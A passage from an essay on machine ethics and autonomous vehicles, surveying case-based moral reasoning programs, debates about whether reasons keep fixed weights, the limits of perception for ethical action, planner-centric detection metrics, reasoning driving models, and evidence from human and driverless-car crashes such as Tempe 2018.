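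Five ethicists graded 20 of these texts and two written by people, without knowing which were which. On a ten-point scale, the program's texts averaged 6.3 for reasonableness, 6.2 for completeness and 6.1 for sensitivity to context. The human texts averaged 8.2, 7.7 and 7.8, though two of the program's texts scored higher than the weaker human one on all three measures. Two human texts are too few for a firm comparison, and they covered different pairs of cases. Several of the ethicists also noticed that the program's texts contained no "what if?" questions.

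Truth-Teller doesn't decide what Victor or Terry should do. It also starts from structured descriptions that already list the reasons on each side, so, like Guarini's network, it doesn't have to identify the morally relevant facts itself.

A later program, SIROCCO, applied principles by comparing cases. McLaren (2003), in *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics*, argues that principles are usually too abstract to deduce a verdict from. But experts often link a principle to particular facts when they explain a decision, and over many cases these links show what the principle means in practice. SIROCCO used links from a large set of professional ethics cases to predict which principles and precedents would be relevant to a new case. It predicted these better with the links than without them, and better than a program that searched the full text.

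A precedent can therefore help determine what a word like "safe" requires, as well as supply a verdict to copy. Still, SIROCCO aimed only to find material for a person to think about. That is understandable, given that McLaren (2006), in *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning*, calls ethical reasoning as difficult a task as any in AI.

*An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making* (Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues, 2008) presents MoralDM, a system that reaches decisions in moral dilemmas and is designed to model how people choose in them. In one dilemma, a convoy is taking food to a refugee camp during a famine. Diverting it to a second camp would save 1,000 people there, but 100 people in the first camp would die. Most participants in the original experiment tended not to divert it.

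MoralDM gives diverting the convoy a utility of 900 and doing nothing a utility of −900. If no sacred value is at stake, meaning a value that people refuse to trade off, it selects the option with the higher utility. Here diverting would cause deaths, which does violate a sacred value, so the program becomes less sensitive to numbers. It uses a setting *k*, between 0 and 1, to judge whether two utilities A and B are close:

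*A and B are close if |A − B| ≤ k × the larger of |A| and |B|.*

A sacred value raises *k*, in this case from 0 to 1. The program then treats the two utilities as close and selects the option that doesn't violate the value, which is to do nothing. (Taken literally, the formula doesn't give this result, because the utilities differ by 1,800 and the right-hand side is at most 900. It does if one ignores the minus sign.)

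A second part of MoralDM works by precedent. It uses the Structure-Mapping Engine to compare the new case with every case it has already solved, and discards weak matches and those in which the utilities are related differently. It then chooses the answer supported by the most remaining cases. In one solved case, MoralDM chose not to move funds from a road safety programme that saves 50 lives a year to another area, where they would save 200. The funds correspond to the convoy and the two areas to the two camps, so the candidate inference is to leave the convoy alone. If the rules and precedent disagree, MoralDM follows the rules, but precedent can supply an answer where the rules give none.

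Dehghani and colleagues report that MoralDM could account for results from two psychological studies, and that it improved as it accumulated examples. But the program was meant to match people's choices, and many philosophers would say that the participants chose wrongly. If they did, the program repeats their error in new cases by following precedent. Someone who thinks the 200 lives should have taken priority would object to the decision about the funds and also to the decision about the convoy, which the program reached partly by copying the first.

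### Learning principles from cases

Other systems use past cases to find a general principle, then apply it to new cases. The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson have worked on this approach for many years. Their paper *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents* proposes that machines act on principles that cases support. Their program GenEth looks for such a principle in cases that ethicists have already judged.

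The method describes each case by scoring how far each possible act satisfies or violates certain duties, then subtracting one act's scores from the other's. In an invented example, a care robot reminds a patient to take a medicine, and the patient refuses. The robot can call a nurse or accept the refusal. The duties are to prevent harm and to respect the patient's autonomy, and scores run from −2 (a serious violation) to +2 (full satisfaction).

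| Medicine refused | Call the nurse (harm, autonomy) | Accept (harm, autonomy) | Difference | Ethicists' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vital antibiotic | +2, −1 | −2, +1 | +4, −2 | Call |
| Vitamin pill | 0, −1 | 0, +1 | 0, −2 | Accept |

A principle that fits both cases is "call the nurse if doing so is better at preventing harm by at least *X*", where *X* can be 1, 2, 3 or 4. Suppose the patient then refuses a mild painkiller and the difference is +2, −2. The robot should call if *X* is 1 or 2, and accept the refusal if *X* is 3 or 4. The first two cases don't settle this, so an ethicist has to decide. If the ethicist decides the robot should accept the refusal, *X* must be 3 or 4, and the robot can apply that to later cases with other medicines.

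Two cases with the same differences count as alike here, even if they look different. If the ethicists gave them opposite verdicts, no principle about those duties could fit both. The ethicists would have to change one verdict or name a further duty that distinguishes the cases. A computer can therefore check whether like cases are treated alike.

In one test, five ethicists agreed with the system's judgement on 123 of 140 questions, or about 88%. One of the five had worked on the project, and 60% of the questions came from cases used in training, so the figure probably overstates how well the principles would do on new cases. Assigning the scores is also a large part of the work. For example, somebody has to judge that refusing an antibiotic out of fear is a −1 for autonomy and not a +1.

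Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, applies a related idea to a simulated agent that must deliver a package across a narrow bridge. People may be standing on the bridge, and people may fall into the river, where they will drown unless the agent rescues them.

The agent's moral reasoning follows a logic developed by the philosopher John Horty, in which reasons are default rules. A default rule lets the agent draw a conclusion unless something overrides it. Examples are "if someone is in the water, rescue them" and "if someone is on the bridge, don't push them off". When both rules apply, the agent must follow both if it can, and otherwise a priority ordering determines which one it follows.

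The agent doesn't start with these rules. At first it may ignore a drowning person and carry on with the delivery. A "moral judge" (another program in the experiments) then tells it that it had a reason to attempt a rescue, and the agent adds the rule. It can learn priorities in the same way. Separate components turn obligations into behaviour, for example by blocking any move that would knock someone off the bridge. In initial tests, the agent learned its reasons from this feedback and acted on them.

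One correction therefore affects every later case with the same morally relevant facts, which is more practical than correcting cases one by one. The weak point is how the rules are ranked. Dargasz suggests that an agent that ranks rescue first, and so pushes one person off the bridge to save another, is arguably reasoning soundly. This is doubtful, because the person it pushes may drown too. A fixed ranking of the two rules also gives the same answer whether the agent would certainly knock the person into the water or only might. Dargasz discusses the approach's neglect of consequences and their probabilities as a problem.

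### Whether a reason always counts the same way

A fixed ranking assumes that reasons keep their relative importance from case to case. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy argues that even whether a feature counts for or against an act can change between cases, a view called holism about reasons. For example, driving at 20 km/h counts in a driver's favour beside parked vans but against the driver in the fast lane of a motorway. Dancy thinks that moral questions have right answers but that nobody needs principles to find them, and has suggested that neural networks might show how people could learn right from wrong without principles.

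An obvious reply is that the real reason in both places is the risk of a collision, which always counts against an act. Driving slowly reduces that risk in one place and increases it in the other. But Väyrynen's *Reasons & Moral Principles* raises the possibility that a consideration explains why an act is wrong without guiding agents with limited minds. Perhaps the risk explains why driving at a given speed is wrong, while the speed is what guides the driver. Holism could then be true of the features a driver or a car can readily detect, but false of whatever makes those features matter.

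A formula, which simplifies everyone's position, makes the disagreement easier to see:

*Balance of reasons for an act = the sum, over its features, of direction (+1 or −1) × strength in this case.*

On the simplest view, a reason's direction and strength are both fixed, so anyone can work out the answer by adding up the reasons. Dancy holds that both can change. Guarini defends a middle position in which the direction stays fixed but the strength varies. For example, planning a killing in advance makes it worse if the planner is a bank robber, but may make it somewhat less bad if the planner is an officer in a defensive war who is trying to keep the killing within the law. In both cases, killing counts against the act. Guarini also allows that some conditions cancel a reason altogether, as when a promise becomes impossible to keep.

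Guarini's argument is partly about learning. If features had no standing tendency to count one way, a learner would have to store a separate verdict for every combination, which means 1,048,576 verdicts for 20 features that can each be present or absent. Nobody could generalise to new cases by learning this way. Dancy largely accepts the point, and holds only that features have a default direction that other features can reverse.

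The argument isn't conclusive even against more extreme views. Many staircases have a light switch at the top and another at the bottom, and whether flipping one up turns the light on depends on the position of the other. Neither switch has a default direction, but people and small neural networks can easily learn the pattern. Learning requires some regularity, but it doesn't have to be a fixed direction for each switch.

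Guarini's other argument uses three versions of a story about people trapped in a cave by a large man stuck in the only exit. In the first, they can get out only by killing him; in the second, they have to wound him gravely; in the third, they just have to ask him to make a little effort. If saving everyone is enough to justify the killing, does the killing still count against the act, or does the need to save lives cancel that objection?

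If the killing no longer counted against the act, nothing would in the first version or the third, and the two should seem morally similar. But the first seems much more like the second. The best explanation is that killing still counts against the act but saving everyone outweighs it. This argument is persuasive about the cave, and it shows how comparing cases can reveal something that a verdict on one case would hide. But it doesn't show that features never switch between counting for and against an act, and Guarini accepts that Dancy's moderate view can allow killing to count against the act here, as it does by default.

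One difficulty for Guarini's position is that the list of conditions that determine whether a reason applies may be too long for anyone to use in reasoning. A network might then have strong general tendencies that a mathematician could describe but nobody could state as a usable principle. Guarini presents this as a possibility between Dancy's view and a morality of principles, and doesn't claim to have shown that it's true of people or of the network.

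The dispute affects how engineers can test a car. If an extra pedestrian near the road can only count against driving faster, testers can add pedestrians to thousands of simulated scenes and treat every scene in which the car speeds up as an error. If Dancy is right, some of those scenes won't be errors. For example, a traffic officer who steps into the road and waves the car on is an extra pedestrian, but the car should go. Guarini could say that the officer's presence still counts against going and that the signal outweighs it, but the testers would have to look at that scene either way.

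## How a situation arose and what may follow from it

In the narrow form of the sufficiency thesis, perception covers only what is present now. The main objection to this form is that two identical scenes can call for different acts because of what happened earlier or what is likely to happen later. For example, a second after a traffic officer waves a car on and lowers their arm, the junction may look exactly as it would if nobody had waved, but the car now has permission to go.

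### Two pairs of identical scenes

At an American all-way stop, every vehicle has to stop, and the first to stop goes first. Suppose a driverless car and a pickup have both been waiting at their lines for a pedestrian, who has just cleared the crossing. If the car stopped eight seconds ago and the pickup five, the car should go, but if the pickup stopped first, the car should wait. A perfect list of current objects, positions and speeds would be the same in both cases.

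The second pair takes place in a hospital. At eight in the morning a patient asks a robot for tea and toast. On most days the robot should bring them. If the patient is having a general anaesthetic at ten, it should not, because food in the stomach could come back up and get into the lungs. The patient's face, words and breakfast tray are the same in both cases.

Two situations can present the same scene but differ in how they arose or what may follow from them. A system that bases its actions only on the present scene has to do the same thing in both, or choose at random. If no single act is right in both, it will sometimes act wrongly. Better perception can't help, because the system already perceives the scene perfectly.

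Someone who thinks accurate perception is sufficient could deny that the driving pair meets this condition, because the car could always let the pickup go first. That would take a few seconds and wrong nobody. But two cars with that policy would wait for each other indefinitely. A similar objection is harder to make about the hospital pair, because a robot that withheld breakfast from every patient in case they were having an operation would neglect its patients every day.

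The future matters here only as far as someone could foresee it. Suppose two streets have the same past and present, but a child happens to run out in only one of them. No driver could tell the streets apart beforehand, so a careful driver would slow down in both. The hospital operation is also in the future, but a surgeon booked it last week, so the robot could have found out about it.

### Counting memory and prediction as perception

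The obvious reply is that perception takes time. People need more than an instant to hear a melody or see a ball roll, and driving software needs more than an instant of input, if only to measure speed. The model in Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) uses the last two seconds. In one of the paper's examples, it yields at an all-way stop to two vehicles that entered the junction earlier and are still in view. In the invented case, two seconds of input wouldn't establish the order of arrival, but ten would, and the two scenes would then be different inputs.

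This is a fair reply to the driving pair. Engineers should obviously give cars some memory, and losing it can be dangerous, as in the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona. But if perception includes memory, it is harder to see where perception stops. If a care-home resident asks a robot on Monday to wake him at three on Thursday, when his daughter will ring, and the robot agrees, he will still look on Thursday just like a man who asked to be left asleep. "Perception" would have to include three days of memory and an understanding that the promise still holds. In the hospital, the crucial fact is in a schedule that no camera has filmed. If looking it up counts as perceiving it, almost any way of finding something out counts too.

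Predicting what the pickup will do next is even harder, because it depends partly on what the car does. The pickup's driver may hold back if the car edges forward. The car therefore needs a separate prediction for each action it could take, before it has taken any of them, and working through these predictions is a large part of planning.

The reply makes the sufficiency thesis easier to defend by changing it to the claim that a system will act ethically if it knows the relevant past and the likely results of everything it could do. But a high score for labelling pictures is hardly evidence that a system has such knowledge, and engineers can no longer use the thesis to decide what to build.

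In research on pilots, situation awareness is roughly a person's grasp of what is going on. The engineer Mica Endsley defined it in 1988 in terms that later became three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what they will do in the near future.

| Level | All-way stop | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving | A pickup is standing at the line on the right | The patient is asking for toast |
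| Comprehending | The pickup stopped first, so it has priority | The patient has to fast before an operation |
| Projecting | The pickup will pull out and may hit the car if both go | Food could get into the patient's lungs |

People can agree at the first level and disagree at the second. A bulletin of the US Aviation Safety Reporting System described a three-engine airliner that lost an engine as it levelled off at 41,000 feet. The crew told the controller that they had shut down an engine and needed to descend to 24,000. The controller cleared them to 37,000 but refused anything lower because of traffic at 35,000. The crew didn't know about that traffic, but otherwise both sides had much the same information about where the aircraft was. The controller had often heard that this type could "fly all day" on two engines and treated the request as routine, while the crew knew that the aircraft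 couldn't stay that high.

The narrow thesis concerns only perception, the first of Endsley's three levels of situation awareness, and the reply about memory and prediction extends it to all three. Endsley treated deciding what to do as a separate step after situation awareness, so even full awareness wouldn't guarantee a good decision.

### The robot and the red tower

Briggs (2012) argues in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* that even accurate perception and a flawless set of moral rules wouldn't be enough for a machine to act ethically. Most work in machine ethics had assumed that someone gives the machine the relevant facts, such as whether a soldier is surrendering. To show how hard those facts are to obtain, Briggs chose a task in which the ethics is trivial.

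An imaginary robot stands in a room with several towers of soda cans. It can identify each tower's owner, and its only moral rule is not to knock down a tower that doesn't belong to its operator. The red tower belongs to someone who is absent. When the operator says "knock down the red tower", the robot correctly refuses. The operator then turns it to face the red tower and tells it to go straight. The robot drives into the tower because nobody gave it the information that this would knock the tower over.

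The robot could see the red tower, and its rule was perfect for the task, but the robot lacked the link between an ordinary movement and its consequence. A programmer can add that link, but then the operator may knock a different tower into the red one, or send the robot through a tower that hides the red one. If the robot can also throw things and repaint towers, the number of links it needs grows very quickly.

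This is a version of the frame problem, which began as a technical puzzle in logic and was later broadened by philosophers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, Daniel Dennett asked how a creature with many beliefs can keep them roughly true when it acts, and Jerry Fodor asked how a robot's program could determine which beliefs to reconsider. Dennett illustrated this with three robots. The first has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a bomb in it. It knows that the battery and the bomb are on the same wagon, but it pulls the wagon out without working out that the bomb will come too. The second tries to work out every consequence of its actions and is still considering irrelevant ones when the bomb goes off. The third runs out of time listing the consequences it should ignore.

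Briggs applies the same point to the moral robot. If the robot checked every way in which an order might lead to a broken tower, it could become unable to act. For a robot guarding people during an attack, failing to act could be as harmful as breaking the rule.

The other half of the argument is about what people believe and intend. In the next version, the robot accepts whatever its operator says. The operator tells it that its sensor is faulty and the red tower is really green, so the robot knocks the tower down. Briggs then has the robot trust its sensors over the operator. The operator says that the owner has just given the tower away, and the robot knocks it down again. This is another pair of identical scenes, since the room looks the same whether or not the owner has given the tower away.

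So the next robot stops believing its operator as soon as it receives an unethical order. This stops the liar, but an honest user, who may have forgotten which tower was whose, can't get the robot to accept an explanation either. Briggs argues that to treat people properly, the robot has to find out whether the operator knows the rule, realises what the order will do, and still wants it done. It could start by pointing out that going straight will knock over the red tower. An honest operator would then apologise and withdraw the order, but a liar could also apologise, and Briggs doesn't claim to have a full solution.

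Care robots would face a serious version of this. Briggs mentions work on doctors who must judge whether a patient is in pain or is lying to obtain painkillers. A patient in pain and one who is lying might say the same words with the same expression, and giving both the same answer would fail one of them.

Part of the argument is dated, because Briggs was writing about robots whose programmers had to supply each link by hand, whereas a current language model would almost certainly predict that driving at a tower of cans will knock it down. But the earlier finding about emotional distractions suggests that picking out what is relevant is still difficult. Knowing more about how objects behave also doesn't help a robot detect the lie about the gift, which requires evidence about the operator or a way to ask the owner.

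### Scoring an error by what it changes

Vehicle researchers have met a related problem in measuring perception. Object detectors are commonly scored by mean average precision, which combines how many of the real objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are real. The score does not depend on what the car is about to do. In *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020) point out that a detector gets roughly the same score whether it always reports a phantom object directly in front of the car or 30 metres behind it. The phantom in front could make the car brake hard for no reason on a busy road, while the one behind would usually make no difference.

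Their alternative scores each error by how much it changes the car's plan. They trained a neural network on about 1.2 million recorded vehicle paths to predict where a car will go, given a map and the objects around it over the last two seconds. It divides the area around the car into squares 30 centimetres wide and gives each square a probability of containing the car at each of several moments over roughly the next four seconds. The researchers run it once with the true objects and once with the objects the detector reported, and then compare the two sets of probabilities:

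*Score = the sum, over future moments and squares, of P × ln(P ÷ Q)*

*P* is the probability given the true objects, and *Q* is the probability given the detected ones. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, so the researchers call the score planning KL-divergence, or PKL. A score of zero means the detector's errors did not change the plan.

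In a simplified, invented example, there is only one future moment and the car either carries on or stops. Two detectors each report every real object and one that isn't there.

| Objects given to the planner | Carries on | Stops | PKL |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true objects | 90% | 10% | – |
| Detector A, with a phantom car 30 metres behind | 90% | 10% | 0 |
| Detector B, with a phantom car straight ahead | 10% | 90% | 1.76 |

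The detectors are equally accurate, but only B's error changes what the car does. Missed objects also differ in how much they affect driving. When Philion and colleagues deleted vehicles from scenes, PKL rose more if the vehicles were close or moving fast, while a widely used detection score hardly changed. They also took 75 scenes where the two scores ranked a pair of error sets differently and asked people which set was more dangerous. In 79% of 730 responses, people chose the set that PKL rated worse. Some comments suggested that the respondents hadn't fully understood the task, but a majority that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

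So the danger of a perceptual error depends on what would follow from it. PKL still doesn't measure whether the plan was good. It is zero by definition whenever perception is perfect, so a car that correctly lists every visible object gets the best possible score even if it drives past the ball at 40 km/h. It also penalizes a change of plan equally whether the change leads to a needless stop or a collision. The results depend on the planner, so *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023), which proposes another score of this type, warns that researchers should compare figures only if they come from the same planner.

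However, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) found in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* that average precision predicted collisions better than a planner-centric score, the average distance between the two planned paths. They tested each of 16 detectors in the same simulated car on 36 routes through heavy traffic. Average precision had a correlation of 0.90 with the number of collisions, compared with 0.77 for the planner-centric score. Giving more weight to nearby objects raised the correlation for average precision to about 0.96.

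This supports the weaker claim that better perception prevents a good deal of harm. It is weaker evidence against PKL, which Schreier and colleagues didn't test, and 16 detectors are too few to rank the scores with much confidence. Half of the detectors were only half-trained, so some were probably much worse than others, and large differences in quality are easy to measure with any score. We can't tell from the correlation how many collisions would remain if detection were perfect.

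### Driving models that give reasons

PKL uses consequences only to evaluate detectors. Other researchers want the car itself to work out why a manoeuvre is right. Nvidia trained Alpamayo-R1 on recorded driving with short written explanations that link each decision to causes visible at the time. The paper *Alpamayo-R1* compares this model with a version trained on the same driving without the explanations.

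Both versions drove 75 difficult 20-second scenarios in AlpaSim, a simulator that reconstructs real streets from recordings. The test was closed-loop, meaning that the simulator carried out each decision and the model had to deal with the result. The car left the road in 17% of scenarios without explanations and 11% with them. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%, but the error ranges were two to three percentage points, so chance could easily account for that. A score that counted only close encounters that were the car's fault barely changed. The explanations seem to have helped the car more with staying on the road than with dealing with other people.

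Other vehicles and pedestrians in these tests repeated their recorded movements whatever the car did. *Lao Siji* (2026), which adapts the driver-assistance software openpilot, used AlpaSim in the same way. This seriously limits what the tests can show about consequences. At the all-way stop, a recorded pickup would pull out on schedule even if the car was in its way, so the test can't show whether a model can predict how others will respond to the car.

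The model can also give a good explanation without acting on it. When Nvidia rewarded a small version of the model only for the quality of its explanations, their average grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but the agreement between explanation and movement fell from 0.62 to 0.53. When Nvidia also rewarded agreement, it rose to 0.85.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested the link between reasoning and action in four driving models. They changed the meaning of a model's explanation, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right", and compared the resulting shift in its planned path with the shift caused by blanking the cameras. In Alpamayo-1.5, Nvidia's newer model, changing the explanation moved the path 14 to 19% as far as blanking the cameras did. In two other models the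 average was about 3%, and deleting the text or replacing it with filler had a much larger effect than changing its meaning.

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether each model's planned path matched the direction given in its explanation. Alpamayo-1.5 ended up on the stated side in only 71 of 155 scenes, about what chance would produce, whereas AutoVLA did so in 187 of 202. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to Alpamayo, because a car that nudges left around a parked truck can be back in the middle of its lane by the end of the planned path. A more encouraging result was that when the researchers edited an object out of the camera images, the new explanations stopped mentioning it.

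Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, asked whether such models can tell which objects matter. Their test divides the visible things in a street scene into three groups:

- An active object is one whose absence over the last two seconds would have changed the car's speed or direction, such as a green light.
- A dormant object makes no difference yet but could within half a second, such as a pedestrian standing beside a crossing.
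- A distractor has no plausible way of affecting the car, such as a vehicle parked well out of its path.

A label can't separate these groups, since two objects labelled "pedestrian" can belong to different ones. The definitions refer to what would have happened or what could happen next. They cover only visible things, though, so they leave out the child behind the van.

The best of 13 models, a general model not trained specifically to drive, answered 70.6% of 7,285 questions correctly. Guessing would have scored about 46%. Alpamayo-1.5 scored 36.9%, but unreadable answers were counted as wrong, which may have lowered the scores of models trained mainly to output paths. How well a model answered these questions had almost no correlation with how well it predicted the human driver's path, though this finding is fairly uncertain with so few models.

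Chembu and colleagues also asked the models to plan for altered scenes, such as one with a red light instead of a green one. UniDrive-VLA, which planned the most accurate paths in unaltered scenes, was off by an average of 0.68 metres in those scenes and 2.90 metres when the alteration would affect the car. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because only the text was altered and the images still showed the original street. A car arguably should rely on its cameras over a sentence that contradicts them, as Briggs's second robot did.

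### Learned world models

A more direct approach is to train a network, called a world model, to predict how the scene will develop. A car can use it to compare possible futures before it moves. Many world models for driving generate future video frames. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning Agent-Centric Vision-Language-Action World Models for Autonomous Driving* that generating frames wastes effort on lighting and texture. They also found that some existing models planned only slightly worse with the images removed, a further sign that such models can plan from general driving habits.

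Their own system, AgentWorld, keeps a compact record for each nearby road user. During training, the network has to predict from that record what the road user is, where it is and where it will go. Training also penalises planned paths that come too close to other road users. The system models how things in the scene affect one another, but it starts from road users that someone has labelled in the training data, so it would have to learn to allow for a hidden child in some other way.

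Developers can also use a world model only in training. *Long-Horizon Consistent and Interaction-Aware World Models for Multi-Style End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes a world model that generates imaginary drives from which the driving network learns. The finished car could then act from habits that reflect likely consequences, without having to predict them on the road, much as a person brakes before thinking about why.

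So far, an explicit world model doesn't guarantee better driving. Bench2Drive is a closed-loop test of 220 simulated routes. The world-model system in *Trajectory Evaluation via Rollout-Free World Model for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2026) successfully completed 31.4% of the routes, slightly more than the systems its developers compared it with. *Multimodal Action Diffusion for Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports 55.0% for a system that generates driving actions by gradually refining random noise, apparently without an explicit world model. The gap doesn't show that predicting the future is useless, because the two systems differ in many other ways and the more successful one may have learned much about consequences without a separate component for it. Nor do the figures estimate how often commercial robotaxis fail, since these are research systems and each short Bench2Drive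 route includes a difficult event.

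## What crashes and field tests show

The weaker version of the sufficiency thesis is that better perception would remove most of the harm. Whether that is true depends on how much of the harm on real roads comes from failing to see, which simulated routes don't show. Some evidence on this comes from crashes that human drivers caused, and some from investigations of driverless cars.

### Why human drivers crash

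The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, examined more than 5,000 crashes from a national survey. All were serious enough to involve a tow truck and a call for emergency medical services. As IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) explains, the researchers read the case files and sorted the drivers' errors into five groups:

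- Sensing and perceiving errors included distraction, blocked visibility and noticing a hazard too late.
- Predicting errors included misjudging a gap, another vehicle's speed or what somebody else was about to do.
- Planning and deciding errors included driving too fast for the conditions, driving aggressively and following too closely.
- Execution and performance errors included choosing the wrong evasive manoeuvre and overcorrecting.
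- Incapacitation covered alcohol, drugs, illness and falling asleep.

Sensing and perceiving errors alone accounted for 23% of the crashes, and incapacitation for another 10%. The researchers assumed that if every vehicle were self-driving, with perfect sensors and software that never malfunctioned, all the crashes in those two groups would be prevented, or about a third of the total. The other two-thirds might still happen if the cars took the same risks as people. Planning and deciding errors contributed to about 40% of the crashes.

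On these figures, better perception alone would prevent less than a quarter of serious crashes, which seems to count against the weaker claim, but 23% could be too low or too high. It could be too low because it leaves out any crash that also involved another kind of error. A crash in which the driver was speeding while looking at a phone isn't counted, though looking up might have been enough to prevent it. It could be too high because it includes crashes involving blocked visibility, which better sensors can't always overcome. If a driver hit a child who ran out from behind a van, the researchers might have counted that as a perceiving error even though nobody could have seen the child. The 40% for planning isn't directly comparable, because it includes every crash in which a planning error played some part.

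Land Line's *Study claims AVs will prevent only 33% of crashes; stakeholders dissent* reports a reply from Partners for Automated Vehicle Education (PAVE), a coalition of companies, nonprofits and academic institutions. PAVE thought the five groups were useful but rejected the assumption that driverless cars would plan as badly as people. It compared the conclusion to saying that a marble won't roll far if it's not round. It said no developer had even hinted at letting passengers put speed ahead of safety. It also expected machines to have a huge advantage in avoiding execution errors, which accounted for 23% of crashes. PAVE claimed that driverless cars could prevent far more than a third of crashes, but accepted that nobody yet had an accurate projection.

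PAVE may well have been right about the cars. But it argued that companies would design them to respond safely to what they perceive, which doesn't support the idea that safety depends mostly on perception. IIHS also wanted companies to design cars this way, for example by making them drive more slowly than a person would where there are many pedestrians or visibility is poor. The two sides mainly disagreed about whether companies would do it.

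### A driver who never looks away

Waymo's researchers have compared their software with an imaginary human driver who is always sober and watching the danger. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2022), Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues used fatal crashes from a ten-year period in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo runs a taxi service. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes without knowing who would use the results or why. The researchers then simulated the crashes with Waymo's software in place of one of the drivers.

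In 52 simulations, the software replaced the driver who had made the first surprising move, such as failing to yield. It avoided all 52 crashes by not making that move. In another 39, it replaced the driver who had to respond. Three of these were rear-end collisions that the car in front could not avoid, which left 36 potentially avoidable crashes.

| | Waymo's software | Always-attentive driver |
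|---|---|---|
| Prevented without urgent braking or steering | 20 of 36 | The same 20, by design |
| Prevented by urgent braking or steering | 12 of the other 16 | 10 of the other 16 |
| Reduction in serious injury risk in those 16 | 93% | 84% |

The attentive-driver model gets credit for the first 20 because it takes over from Waymo's software only when an emergency begins, so it starts with the software's speed and position. The study therefore shows that an attentive person would react nearly as well as the software in an emergency, but not how many crashes attention alone would prevent.

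In more than half of the avoidable crashes, nobody had to brake hard. Scanlon and colleagues attribute this partly to noticing the other road user early, which is a matter of perception, and partly to habits such as keeping to the speed limit and slowing down in case a waiting car pulls out. The figures don't separate the two, but one case shows the effect of speed. The original driver was travelling just below the limit when another vehicle turned left across the road. The attentive model used Waymo's speed, which was the limit, and had a slightly higher risk of serious injury than the original driver.

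The study also contains some evidence that quick perception helps. All six crashes that the attentive driver didn't prevent involved someone turning left across its path. Waymo's software did better in each of them, mainly because it responded sooner. In three of the six, the attentive driver hadn't started to brake or steer before impact. But 16 emergencies is a small sample, and Waymo was testing its own product in its own simulator, although it simulated sensor noise and assumed unusually long processing delays.

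### The death in Tempe

Driverless cars record what their software detected and planned, so investigators can sometimes tell whether a car failed to detect something or detected it and then did the wrong thing. In the best-documented case, an Uber test car with an operator in the driver's seat killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018.

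The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last few seconds from the car's data. The table below shortens the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Software's label for Herzberg | Predicted path |
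|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, with a collision imminent |

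The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from how objects with the same label usually move. Whenever the label changed, it discarded the earlier positions, so although Herzberg had been crossing the road for several seconds, the software treated her as a new object after each relabelling. When it labelled her a vehicle or a bicycle for long enough, it predicted that she would travel along the lane like other traffic. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and Uber had not designed the software to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

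The software failed to recognise Herzberg, so the Tempe crash isn't a counterexample to the strict sufficiency thesis. But it could have predicted her path from her earlier movement without the right label, and that could have saved her, because something moving steadily across a road will probably keep going. The car was travelling at about 45 mph (72 km/h). By a rough calculation, it could have stopped within about 42 metres without exceeding Uber's own braking limits, and it covered that distance in just over two seconds. The sensors first detected her about three and a half seconds before the car would have had to start braking. Uber later changed the software so that it kept an object's history when the label changed.

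The car also failed after it had detected the danger. With 1.2 seconds left, the software determined that a collision was imminent, then delayed braking for one second to check the hazard and give the operator a chance to take over. Uber had built in this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. This is the same trade-off as in the choice of a cost matrix, but here it came after detection. After that second, the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision, and the software was designed not to brake hard just to make an impact less severe. The car sounded an alert, planned a gradual slowdown, and hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h).

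Volvo, which made the car, had fitted its own emergency braking system, but it was off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated its system's response to 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The system braked about 1.4 seconds before impact, and in 17 of the variations the car avoided her because slowing down gave her time to get clear. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo was assessing its own product and assumed ideal sensors, so the real system might have done worse. Still, the simulation suggests that prompt braking could have saved her even that late.

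The NTSB named a different probable cause, the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her. It blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture for several contributing factors, including poor oversight of operators. Uber relied on the operator to handle emergencies that the software couldn't, but she had been looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving.

### The pedestrian under the Cruise car

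On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). In a recall notice the following month, Cruise said the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and so tried to move the car out of traffic.

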